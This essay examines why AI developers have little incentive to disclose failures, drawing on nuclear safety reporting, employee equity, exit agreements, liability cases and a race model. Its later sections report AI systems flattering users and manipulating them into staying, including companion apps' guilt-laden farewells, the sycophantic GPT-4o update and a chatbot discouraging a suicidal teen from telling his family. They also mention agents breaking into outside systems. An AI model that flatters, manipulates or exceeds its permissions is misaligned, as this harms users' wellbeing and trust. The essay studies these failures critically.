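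INPO collects reports of equipment failures and operators' errors from every plant. Its staff pick out the problems that could happen elsewhere and send the other plants a warning with recommended changes. Teams that include engineers from rival companies inspect each plant about every two years and check whether it has acted on those warnings. Managers who ignore INPO's advice will therefore have to explain why to their peers, whereas an airline can ignore an ASRS bulletin without anyone noticing.

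Despite the fear of another accident, many companies paid little attention to INPO's recommendations in its first few years, according to Rees. They took more notice once INPO began grading the plants and announcing the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives. A poor grade could also raise a company's insurance premiums. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO, which had been warning the plant's owner for years, then sharply criticised its management to the board. The company's top executives left soon afterwards.

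Rees also thought that INPO depended on the NRC, because a company that defied its peers knew that the regulator could close its plant. Federal law also gives each company a direct financial stake in the others' safety, whatever the public thinks of nuclear power. If an accident does more damage than the plant's own insurance will cover, every reactor operator in the country must help pay, up to a limit that now exceeds $150 million per reactor.

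The companies also had little to lose by being candid with each other. Most were regional monopolies, so another company that learned of a fault could not use it to take their customers, as a rival airline or AI developer might. INPO also kept the reports confidential. When a campaign group sued the NRC for copies INPO had given it, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold them. Members therefore reported freely to one another but told the public much less.

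Emergency shutdowns became far rarer during the 1980s, but the NRC had also tightened its rules, so the decline can't all be credited to INPO. Mutual exposure also didn't stop every company from hiding a fault when disclosure would have been expensive. In 2001 the NRC wanted Davis-Besse, the plant with the stuck valve in 1977, to shut down early so that inspectors could look for cracks in the reactor's lid. Its operator gave the NRC false information about past inspections and won permission to run for several more weeks. When workers examined the lid in early 2002, they found that acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the reactor's cooling water.

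## What AI developers and their firms lose when their systems do harm

An engineer at an AI laboratory is rarely among the people her system hurts. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, including all 5,000 of the firm's employees. If a fault injures users at random, employees will suffer about one in every 100,000 of the injuries. Each engineer's exposure share is 1 in 500 million, compared with 1.3% for the pilot in the earlier example. An engineer who commutes in her own firm's driverless taxis runs a larger risk, but she is one passenger among many thousands. Her main ties to the product are her job and her stock in the firm.

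### Shares in the firm

OpenAI gave its roughly 4,000 employees an average of $1.5 million each in shares in 2025, according to Fore (2026) in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. The total came to 46.2% of its revenue. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts the average share of revenue at 18 technology companies at about 6%. OpenAI is not listed on a stock exchange, but staff can sell some of their shares. In August 2026 it let current and former employees sell about $7 billion worth, according to 李 in *IPO前再套现*.

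Anthropic's staff hold even more. The firm listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) divides the staff's options and restricted shares among about 5,300 employees, which gives an average of $43.9 million each. The typical employee has much less, because early hires hold a large share and the total probably includes awards to people who have left. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million, which puts the median at about $10 million.

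If an engineer holds $10 million in Anthropic shares and an Anthropic model does $1 billion of harm that the firm pays for in full, the firm loses about 1/1,500 of its value and she loses about $6,700. Her exposure share is 0.0007%, roughly 1/2,000 of the pilot's.

Disclosing the fault could cost her far more. If the news lowers the share price by 1%, she loses $100,000. The engineer in the earlier example had no shares and would report if her conscience was worth more than $10,000 to her. With these shares, and a one in ten chance that her report causes such a fall, her expected loss rises by $10,000, so her conscience would have to be worth more than $20,000.

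Shares give her a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the firm, since a failure that halved the price would cost her $5 million. But a private fix protects that money just as well as a report does, and without the bad publicity. She also doesn't have to keep the shares for long. Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell 10% of their stock on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*). Insider-trading law forbids them to sell because of a fault the public doesn't know about, but many will sell for other reasons, such as buying a house, and a later failure will then cost them less.

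A firm's share price mostly follows growth. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which disappointed investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to unpopular models, a strong competitor and customers' worries about how long the firm keeps their data. An injury to a user affects the share price only if the firm has to pay her or if her story drives away customers or brings in regulators.

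Anthropic has tried to keep some power away from its shareholders. Trustees with no financial stake can elect most of its directors, and as a public benefit corporation it must weigh the interests of people its conduct affects, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). However, Mowshowitz concludes from an earlier version of the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trustees. Both groups have a large financial stake in the share price. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but the charities will also get more if the price is high.

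### OpenAI's exit agreements

Companies can also use shares to keep employees silent. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen the agreement and broke the story in Vox. The agreement banned criticism for life and prohibited signatories from acknowledging that it existed.

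OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said that he had not known about the threat to people's shares and that the firm had never carried it out. Vox then published leaked documents with Altman's signature on some of the provisions, though he may have signed without reading closely. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* summarises the documents and reports that some people had only a week to decide and that most signed.

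On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel any vested shares (those they had already earned). It also released most of them from their promise not to criticise the firm, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It did not release people whose agreements also bound OpenAI not to criticise them.

The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out. Someone with $2 million in vested shares who thought speaking out carried a one in four chance of losing them faced an expected loss of $500,000. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign although he expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned. He kept the shares in the end, but his refusal showed that he was willing to give up at least that much to be free to speak. This is a rare measurement of m, the value a person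 puts on conscience.

### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI laboratories published an open letter. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that firms had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from warning the public, and that whistleblower laws mostly covered illegal acts when many AI risks were still legal. They asked firms for four commitments:

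- No agreement may forbid criticism about risk, and no firm may punish such criticism by interfering with a person's vested shares.
- Staff can raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Staff can also raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Firms will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

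Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four who still worked there all signed anonymously. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the group for giving few details of the recklessness it alleged. The criticism is fair, but ordinary confidentiality agreements still bound the signatories after OpenAI had dropped its ban on criticism. All four of their requests would have made disclosure easier, and they did not ask for staff to bear more of the harm from AI systems.

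### Risks to a career

Two years later, OpenAI fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports their claim that the company punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

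Nobody outside OpenAI has established whether the information concerned an incident. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a report that at least some of it described the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a firm has good reason to protect. But the firings probably raised c for everyone else at the company. A colleague considering taking a safety concern to an outside group now knows that three people lost their jobs after allegedly sharing information with one. California's whistleblower law generally would not protect that colleague, whereas a pilot who reports to NASA has immunity within set limits.

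Some researchers can risk speaking out. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes leading scientists who publicly attack their employers' strategy and keep their jobs, because few people can do their work and rivals have offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars. If they lost their jobs, they may easily find others. Junior engineers have less protection, and even famous ones may feel free to give opinions about AI but not to describe a particular failure. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reported that in November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind were still asking for release from confidentiality agreements so that they could discuss AI's risks.

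### Claims against AI firms

The firm's exposure share depends first on whether the people it harms can make it pay. An injured user can sue for negligence, which requires proof that the firm was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury. She can also argue that the product was defective. American courts have often disagreed about whether software counts as a product, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, includes software and AI. It also lets courts order firms to disclose evidence.

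Users may also have accepted a limit on what they can claim. OpenAI's terms of use have capped its liability at $100 or what the user paid over the previous 12 months, whichever is more. Courts are often reluctant to enforce such caps when someone has been physically injured.

Outsiders have not accepted such terms, but their claims can be harder to prove. In 2023 ChatGPT generated a false statement that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation and lost in 2025, partly because the only person who had read the statement did not believe it. An organisation can sue if an AI agent breaks into its computers, but American hacking law requires intent, and it isn't obvious whose intent counts when no human chose the target.

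The table lists three sums that firms have agreed to pay or that courts have awarded. The last column compares each sum with the firm's total revenue, using the third quarter of 2026 for Anthropic and 2024 for the others.

| Case | Who was harmed | Sum | Time to take in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's settlement over pirated books, 2025 | Authors and publishers | $1.5 billion | 8 days |
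| Jury award against Tesla over an Autopilot crash, 2025 | Two bystanders, one of whom died | $243 million | Less than a day |
| Tribunal order against Air Canada over its chatbot's advice, 2024 | One passenger | C$812 | About a second |

After a man's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot misinformed him about discounted fares. A tribunal made the airline pay because it was using the chatbot, but made no order against whoever built it. Tesla contested a jury's award against it. Families who sued over the deaths of chatbot users have settled some cases on undisclosed terms, and California sued OpenAI only weeks ago over break-ins by the company's agents.

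These sums do not rise with the severity of the harm. Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, although nobody had been hurt. The authors had two advantages over most injured users. There was a list of the books the firm had taken, and US copyright law sets damages for each work without requiring proof of a loss. Someone who followed a chatbot's bad medical advice has to show what the chatbot advised and that she would have stayed well if she had not followed it.

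Comparing the payments with revenue understates their size. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter, so the $1.5 billion settlement was more than ten weeks of operating profit. When Anthropic agreed to settle, its revenue was running at only about $5 billion a year, but it had just raised $13 billion from investors and could pay without much difficulty.

The Tesla case allows a rough estimate of s. The jury put the harm at $129 million, held Tesla one-third responsible and added $200 million as punishment. If the award stands, Tesla will pay about 1.9 times that harm. But most injuries never reach a jury. If one in a hundred did and every award followed the same pattern, the firm would pay 1.9% of the total harm, close to the pilot's 1.3%.

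The largest developers can now pay for much bigger disasters than the $10 billion AI firm in the earlier example. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion shortly before its listing. That could cover compensation for thousands of deaths, but only 13% of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, so victims might have to compete with its suppliers for the money.

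### Customers, investors and rivals

Investors have sometimes punished an AI firm severely for a trivial mistake. In February 2023, an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard included a wrong answer about a space telescope. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by nearly 8% in a day, reducing its market value by about $100 billion. The mistake hurt nobody, and investors were probably worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft and OpenAI. The shares had recovered by May.

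More serious failures have not always hurt the firms responsible. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's firm xAI, praised Hitler in posts on the social network X. Six days later the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for xAI and three of its rivals. The contracts must have been in preparation for some time, but the department could have delayed xAI's.

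The autumn of 2026 was a harder test, because investors had plenty of bad news about AI. OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, had opened an investigation of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet when Anthropic listed in November, it sold its shares for more than the $70 to $78 it had estimated two days earlier. Investors may have expected the incidents to cost little, or growth to make up for the cost.

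There is also little sign that customers left OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic, the rival best placed to win worried customers, lost ground to OpenAI and others that quarter. A quarter is a short time for a large company to change suppliers, and much of the bad news came out only in September. Still, model quality seems to have mattered more to customers than the break-in did.

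Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, lost nearly everything after an accident in San Francisco. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise did not make the dragging clear to regulators. California suspended its permits, the chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the service, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Cruise reportedly settled with the pedestrian for between $8 million and $12 million, which was far less. Part of the larger loss was a penalty for poor disclosure, because the state accused the company of withholding video of the accident.

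The failure did not ruin the firm's main rival, Waymo. California allowed Waymo to expand into Los Angeles in March 2024, and by April 2025 the company was providing 250,000 paid rides a week across several cities. Waymo would probably have grown anyway, but losing its main competitor may have helped. A failure at one firm can benefit its competitors, as can happen after a small air crash.

Regulators can still make one company's failure hurt its rivals, as nuclear companies found after Three Mile Island. The FTC is investigating Anthropic as well as OpenAI, although OpenAI's break-ins had drawn most of the attention. So far, rivals have faced inquiries and new rules, but no regulator has ordered a months-long shutdown of the whole AI industry.

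A firm may have more to fear from losing its own researchers. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI companies must prioritise safety to keep their best researchers. A firm that hides a serious failure could lose people it cannot replace if they find out. But the same fear could lead managers to tell fewer employees about the failure.

### Developers who use their own systems

The best objection is that AI developers are more exposed to harm from their own systems than these figures suggest. They write code with their own models and run agents on their own computers, so an agent that deletes files or gets around its restrictions may harm them before anyone else. They will also notice an agent's mistakes sooner than a surgeon notices a patient's infection.

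That is real shared fate, but it mostly encourages a laboratory to fix the fault privately, since it usually controls both the faulty agent and the computers the agent runs on. If the same fault then damages a rival's servers, the first laboratory may even gain.

Firms can neglect a danger even when they would be the main victims. William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years, told a US Senate subcommittee that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4 (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). OpenAI would have lost some of its most valuable property in a theft, yet by his account it did not make internal security a priority. Saunders had left the company by then and was arguing for regulation, so OpenAI might describe its priorities differently.

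### Catastrophe as a shared fate

A large enough catastrophe would kill developers along with everyone else. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. If they and their staff believe this, they think they are in more danger than airline pilots are. A pilot's chance of dying in a crash over a whole career is well under 1%, while many AI researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% or more.

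An engineer who values her life at $13 million, as the pilot did, has the same stake in preventing extinction as the pilot has in preventing a crash. Her exposure share is almost zero because she would be one of eight billion victims, but the total harm is proportionally larger.

The difference lies in what one report can achieve and what it costs. If reporting has an expected cost of $10,000 to a developer, it is in her own interest only if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 1,300. Hardly any single report could do that. If a report lowers the chance by one in a billion, it is worth about $100 million to humanity as a whole but 1.3 cents to her, so a developer who reports on those terms does it for other people.

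If she had immunity and only $50 worth of time to lose, reporting would need to reduce her risk by 1 in 260,000 to be worthwhile. A warning about a serious fault in a leading model might conceivably achieve that if several laboratories were about to repeat the fault. As with the pilot, a shared danger could persuade her to report only when she had little to lose by doing so.

The motive is weaker still because an engineer who reports today could lose her job this month, while the catastrophe may be years away and may never come. She can also hope that a colleague will report instead. If she believes her firm is more careful than its rivals, she may think that slowing it down with a report would make a catastrophe more likely. She would then see Δp as negative and could stay silent without feeling guilty.

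### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how that fear of rivals can outweigh a common interest in survival. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI avoids a disaster, which would harm every team.

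Each team values a disaster at 0 and its own safe victory at 1. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its "enmity", which is 0 if it doesn't mind who wins and 1 if losing would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose perfect safety, the other team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.7. The second team would take that gamble, because it is worth almost 0.7 to them, compared with 0.5 for letting the leader win.

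The leader has to cut its safety to 0.6 to stay ahead. The second team could now win only by going below 0.3, and letting the leader win is also worth 0.3 to it (half of 0.6), so it gains nothing by overtaking. The leader wins, with a 40% chance of disaster. Both teams are worse off than if the leader had won with perfect safety, since the leader's expected payoff is 0.6 instead of 1 and the second team's is 0.3 instead of 0.5.

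In this version of the model, the winner's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 70%. Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities.

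The teams in this model would all suffer the same disaster, yet they still accept a large risk of it. The model does not include reporting, but reporting would take time, as precautions do, and might help a rival. The result about information concerns skill, so it is an argument against warning others of a hazard only if the warning also reveals how advanced the firm's system is. A warning that made safety easier for everyone could reduce the danger.

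The model is also very simple, with one race, one winner, no regulator, and no way for the teams to make a binding agreement. But Anthropic's position resembles that of the leader in the model. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic, in its filing, supports slowing the most advanced AI work only if the whole industry does so, and warns that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI.

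### Staff who spoke out or resigned

Fear of catastrophe has nonetheless led some people to resign or speak out. Saunders resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to make responsible decisions on its own about AI that could do most human jobs. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings in February 2026. Later that year Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and attacked its safety practices, and several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns.

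More than 1,000 employees of AI companies also backed a petition called "pacing the frontier". That is roughly a tenth of the combined staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google employees signed too, and including Google's staff makes the fraction much smaller. Signing with a thousand others is far safer than reporting alone.

Self-interest cannot explain the resignations, since leaving a firm does not protect anyone from a disaster that would kill everybody. Conscience is the more likely motive, and believing that their own families are in danger may well strengthen it. The resignations show that m can be very large in an industry where s is tiny.

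Most of them, however, have warned about the industry's direction, and few have described a particular failure in enough detail for another laboratory to avoid repeating it. Resigning also cuts a person off from the test results and internal discussions that would reveal the next failure. Saunders asked the senators for a clear point of contact where people still inside could report such information, and for legal protection for those who use it.

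## When harmful use is also profitable use

Airlines don't profit from crashes. Boeing saved money by keeping quiet about MCAS, but the crashes then cost it billions. Some AI firms face no such loss, because the behaviour that hurts a user can also keep her using the product. If a chatbot assures a man that his friends are all in the wrong, he may lose those friends and then talk to the chatbot more. The firm would count him as a loyal customer even though his family would say he had been harmed.

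The clearest examples are features that make people emotionally attached to a chatbot and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when that means being inaccurate or working against their interests. Both may lead people to use a product more often and for longer, which many firms turn into revenue.

### How a harmful trait spreads

Developers refine a chatbot with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a question, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. Part of the score can come from users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. If users tend to approve of flattering answers, training will produce more flattery, even if nobody at the firm wanted it.

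The firm then usually runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a random group of users and comparing their ratings and return visits with everyone else's. Suppose 70% of people come back the next day to the old version and 71% to a more flattering one. With 100,000 people in each group, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, so the new version looks like a clear success. If the flattery also drives one user in 100,000 into a delusion, the test group will contain about one such person, who will probably come back the next day and be counted among the 71%.

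Once the trait is in the product, removing it costs the firm money. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and its flattery earns an extra 20 cents a year from each, or $100 million in total. Suppose the flattery also seriously injures one user in a million each year, or 500 people, and each injury does $1 million of harm. If victims can make the firm pay for only one injury in a hundred, the firm pays $5 million a year for a trait that earns it $100 million.

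Removing the flattery would cost the firm the $100 million in profit (g in the earlier inequality), whether a report forced the change or the firm made it privately. Removing it would make financial sense only if the firm had to pay for more than a fifth of the injuries.

This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. People also return to a product because it is useful, so a manager who sees return visits rise may sincerely believe users are better off.

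### Experiments on flattery

The argument depends on whether people prefer flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The test material included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

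Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 Americans each discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half got a chatbot that took their side. Afterwards, that half rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other half did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated the chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

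The comparison is somewhat unfair because the less flattering chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The instructions appear in a 2025 preprint with the same title. Most people would rather not return to a chatbot like that, so the 13% may reflect scolding as much as flattery. The figure also comes from a questionnaire, and nobody counted whether these people came back.

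Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, dealt with the first problem by adding a neutral chatbot that presented several points of view. They had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, not that it gave better advice. Cheng and Lee were among the researchers, so the study is not a fully independent replication.

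In a three-week study of 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of a flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of a neutral one. The difference was small, and both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with a flattering chatbot blamed the other person in a quarrel no more than those who talked to a neutral one. This suggests that some of the harm Cheng and colleagues measured arose because they compared flattery with disapproval.

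More flattery does not always increase approval. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 398 people each use one of four versions of the same model to discuss politics or get feedback on their emails. One version had instructions to put accuracy first, two had instructions to flatter to different degrees, and the last had no special instructions. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But they rated the flattering versions no higher than the ordinary one and did not have longer conversations with them.

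The ordinary version was already fairly sycophantic. It agreed with users' stated opinions 72% of the time on one test, compared with 55% for the accurate version and 90% for the most flattering. When someone repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong answer, it stayed accurate 60% of the time, compared with 82% for the accurate version and 9% for the most flattering. A firm with a model like this has little to gain from adding flattery but could lose approval by removing some, which gives it a reason not to fix the existing sycophancy.

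The appeal of AI that seeks a relationship may also wear off. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a model's internal calculations to make it warmer or colder. About 2,000 British adults talked to one of the versions every weekday for four weeks. In the first conversation, people rated the versions that sought a relationship 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than those that avoided one. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Moderately warm versions did better than very warm ones throughout.

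Even so, people grew more attached. Those with the warmer versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, and the difference widened over the month, but their mental and social health did not improve. Kirk and colleagues concluded that short-term ratings overstate how much people will like such a chatbot later. A firm that tests a new version for a few days could therefore pick one that its customers will enjoy less but find harder to leave.

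### Companion apps that discourage leaving

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, depend on engagement more directly than general chatbots do. Many earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. On each of six popular apps, they had an AI model hold 200 short conversations, end each one with a farewell, and record the reply.

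On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional tactics to keep the user there, such as guilt or a hint of something left to say. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes mental wellbeing and is legally a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies. This does not show that anyone at the other firms designed the replies. A model may learn to write clingy replies from romantic fiction or from training on long conversations. Replika said at the time that its companion lets users log off easily and even encourages breaks.

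To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied either neutrally or with one of five manipulative tactics copied from the apps, and people could then leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and said how they would feel about the company behind the chatbot. The table shows average results from both experiments, and its last two columns use a scale of 0 to 100.

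| Chatbot's reply to a goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Would stop using the app | Company deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 17 |
| Hint of one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 17 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 37 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 20 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 16 |
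| Plea not to be abandoned | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 31 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer, but they stayed out of curiosity, to object, or in many cases to be polite, not because they were enjoying themselves. An extra minute and a half is not much, and three-quarters of a sample of those who stayed said again that they wanted to leave.

Customers punish firms for crude manipulation. Replies that pretended to grab the user's arm, or begged her to stay, made people want to quit the app and see its maker sued. But replies hinting that there was one more thing to say were the most effective at keeping people, and they provoked no more hostility than a neutral farewell. If firms drop only the tactics that customers resent, they will keep the one that works best.

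### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that many users found absurdly flattering. OpenAI soon published its own account. Six months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) added a good deal to it in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article for which they interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

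Signs of trouble appeared before the update. In March, Sam Altman and other leaders received odd emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Late that month the company released a version called GG, which was already sycophantic.

For the April update, engineers built many versions and tested the best few on some of the public. Users preferred the answers from a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it every day, according to four employees. OpenAI had also added a reward during training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

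The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and thought it seemed off. One member said it was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The team therefore had only its impressions to weigh against good test scores and happy users, and the company decided to release the update.

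HH reached the public on 24 and 25 April, and users began complaining about its flattery almost at once. When one user jokingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), appeared on 29 April and said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. It describes the new reward, which OpenAI says probably weakened a stronger one that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI also admits that some expert testers had felt something was slightly wrong, and calls the launch "the wrong call". The company promised to add tests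 for sycophancy and to block future launches over bad behaviour even when users seemed to like a model.

OpenAI's admission was unusually candid and came within a week, and any rival could have learned from it. But millions of people had already seen the flattery, so admitting to it did OpenAI little harm, and by going back to the earlier version it gave up only a few days of any extra engagement.

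OpenAI was less open about what outsiders could not see. It wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. (Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests.) OpenAI reported that test users had liked HH but did not mention that they came back more often. It also described the restored version, GG, as more balanced, although Altman had already written on X that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the previous version.

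Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases alone cannot establish that the chatbot caused the crises, since some would have happened anyway. OpenAI told the reporters that it aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful.

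### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after talking to ChatGPT about suicide for months. HH, the withdrawn update, came out two weeks later, so it had nothing to do with his death. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family and eventually gave him instructions.

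His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that its systems had detected how serious his conversations were but let them continue because the company put engagement and session length ahead of his safety. In their complaint, they say OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If so, the company held a detailed record of a near miss for months before he died. However, its investigators were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm, so perhaps no employee ever saw the flags.

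In October the Raines went further and accused OpenAI of intentional misconduct. *News Alert* (2025), a summary from their side, alleges that the company twice removed suicide safeguards to increase engagement. Part of the evidence is in OpenAI's guidelines, which TIME compared. Under the July 2022 guidelines, ChatGPT had to refuse to discuss self-harm. Under those of May 2024, it "should not change or quit the conversation" but must not encourage self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called this an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement".

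The guidelines show that the rule changed but not why. Keeping a suicidal person talking increases engagement, but a crisis counsellor might also do it, because a flat refusal could leave the person alone at the worst moment. The Raines would need internal messages or testimony to prove that engagement was the motive.

OpenAI denies causing the death. In its response to the court that November, the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safety measures. OpenAI had acknowledged outside court in August that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

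Two of the seven claims in the Raines' *First Amended Complaint* are for failure to warn, so the case is partly about what OpenAI knew and did not disclose. Courts have not yet decided that question. In February 2026 a San Francisco court began handling the Raines' case together with similar ones, including one brought by the Tech Justice Law Project, and the families were still in that court in December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits in October 2026.

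### Character.AI

The first case of this kind concerned Character.AI, a companion app popular with teenagers. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming deeply attached to one of its characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, alleging that the company had designed the app to make children dependent on it. The company replied that it took safety seriously and argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. The judge rejected that argument and let most of the claims proceed, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes.

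Character.AI and Google, which the family had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence. A settlement like this can compensate a family without making public what the company knew.

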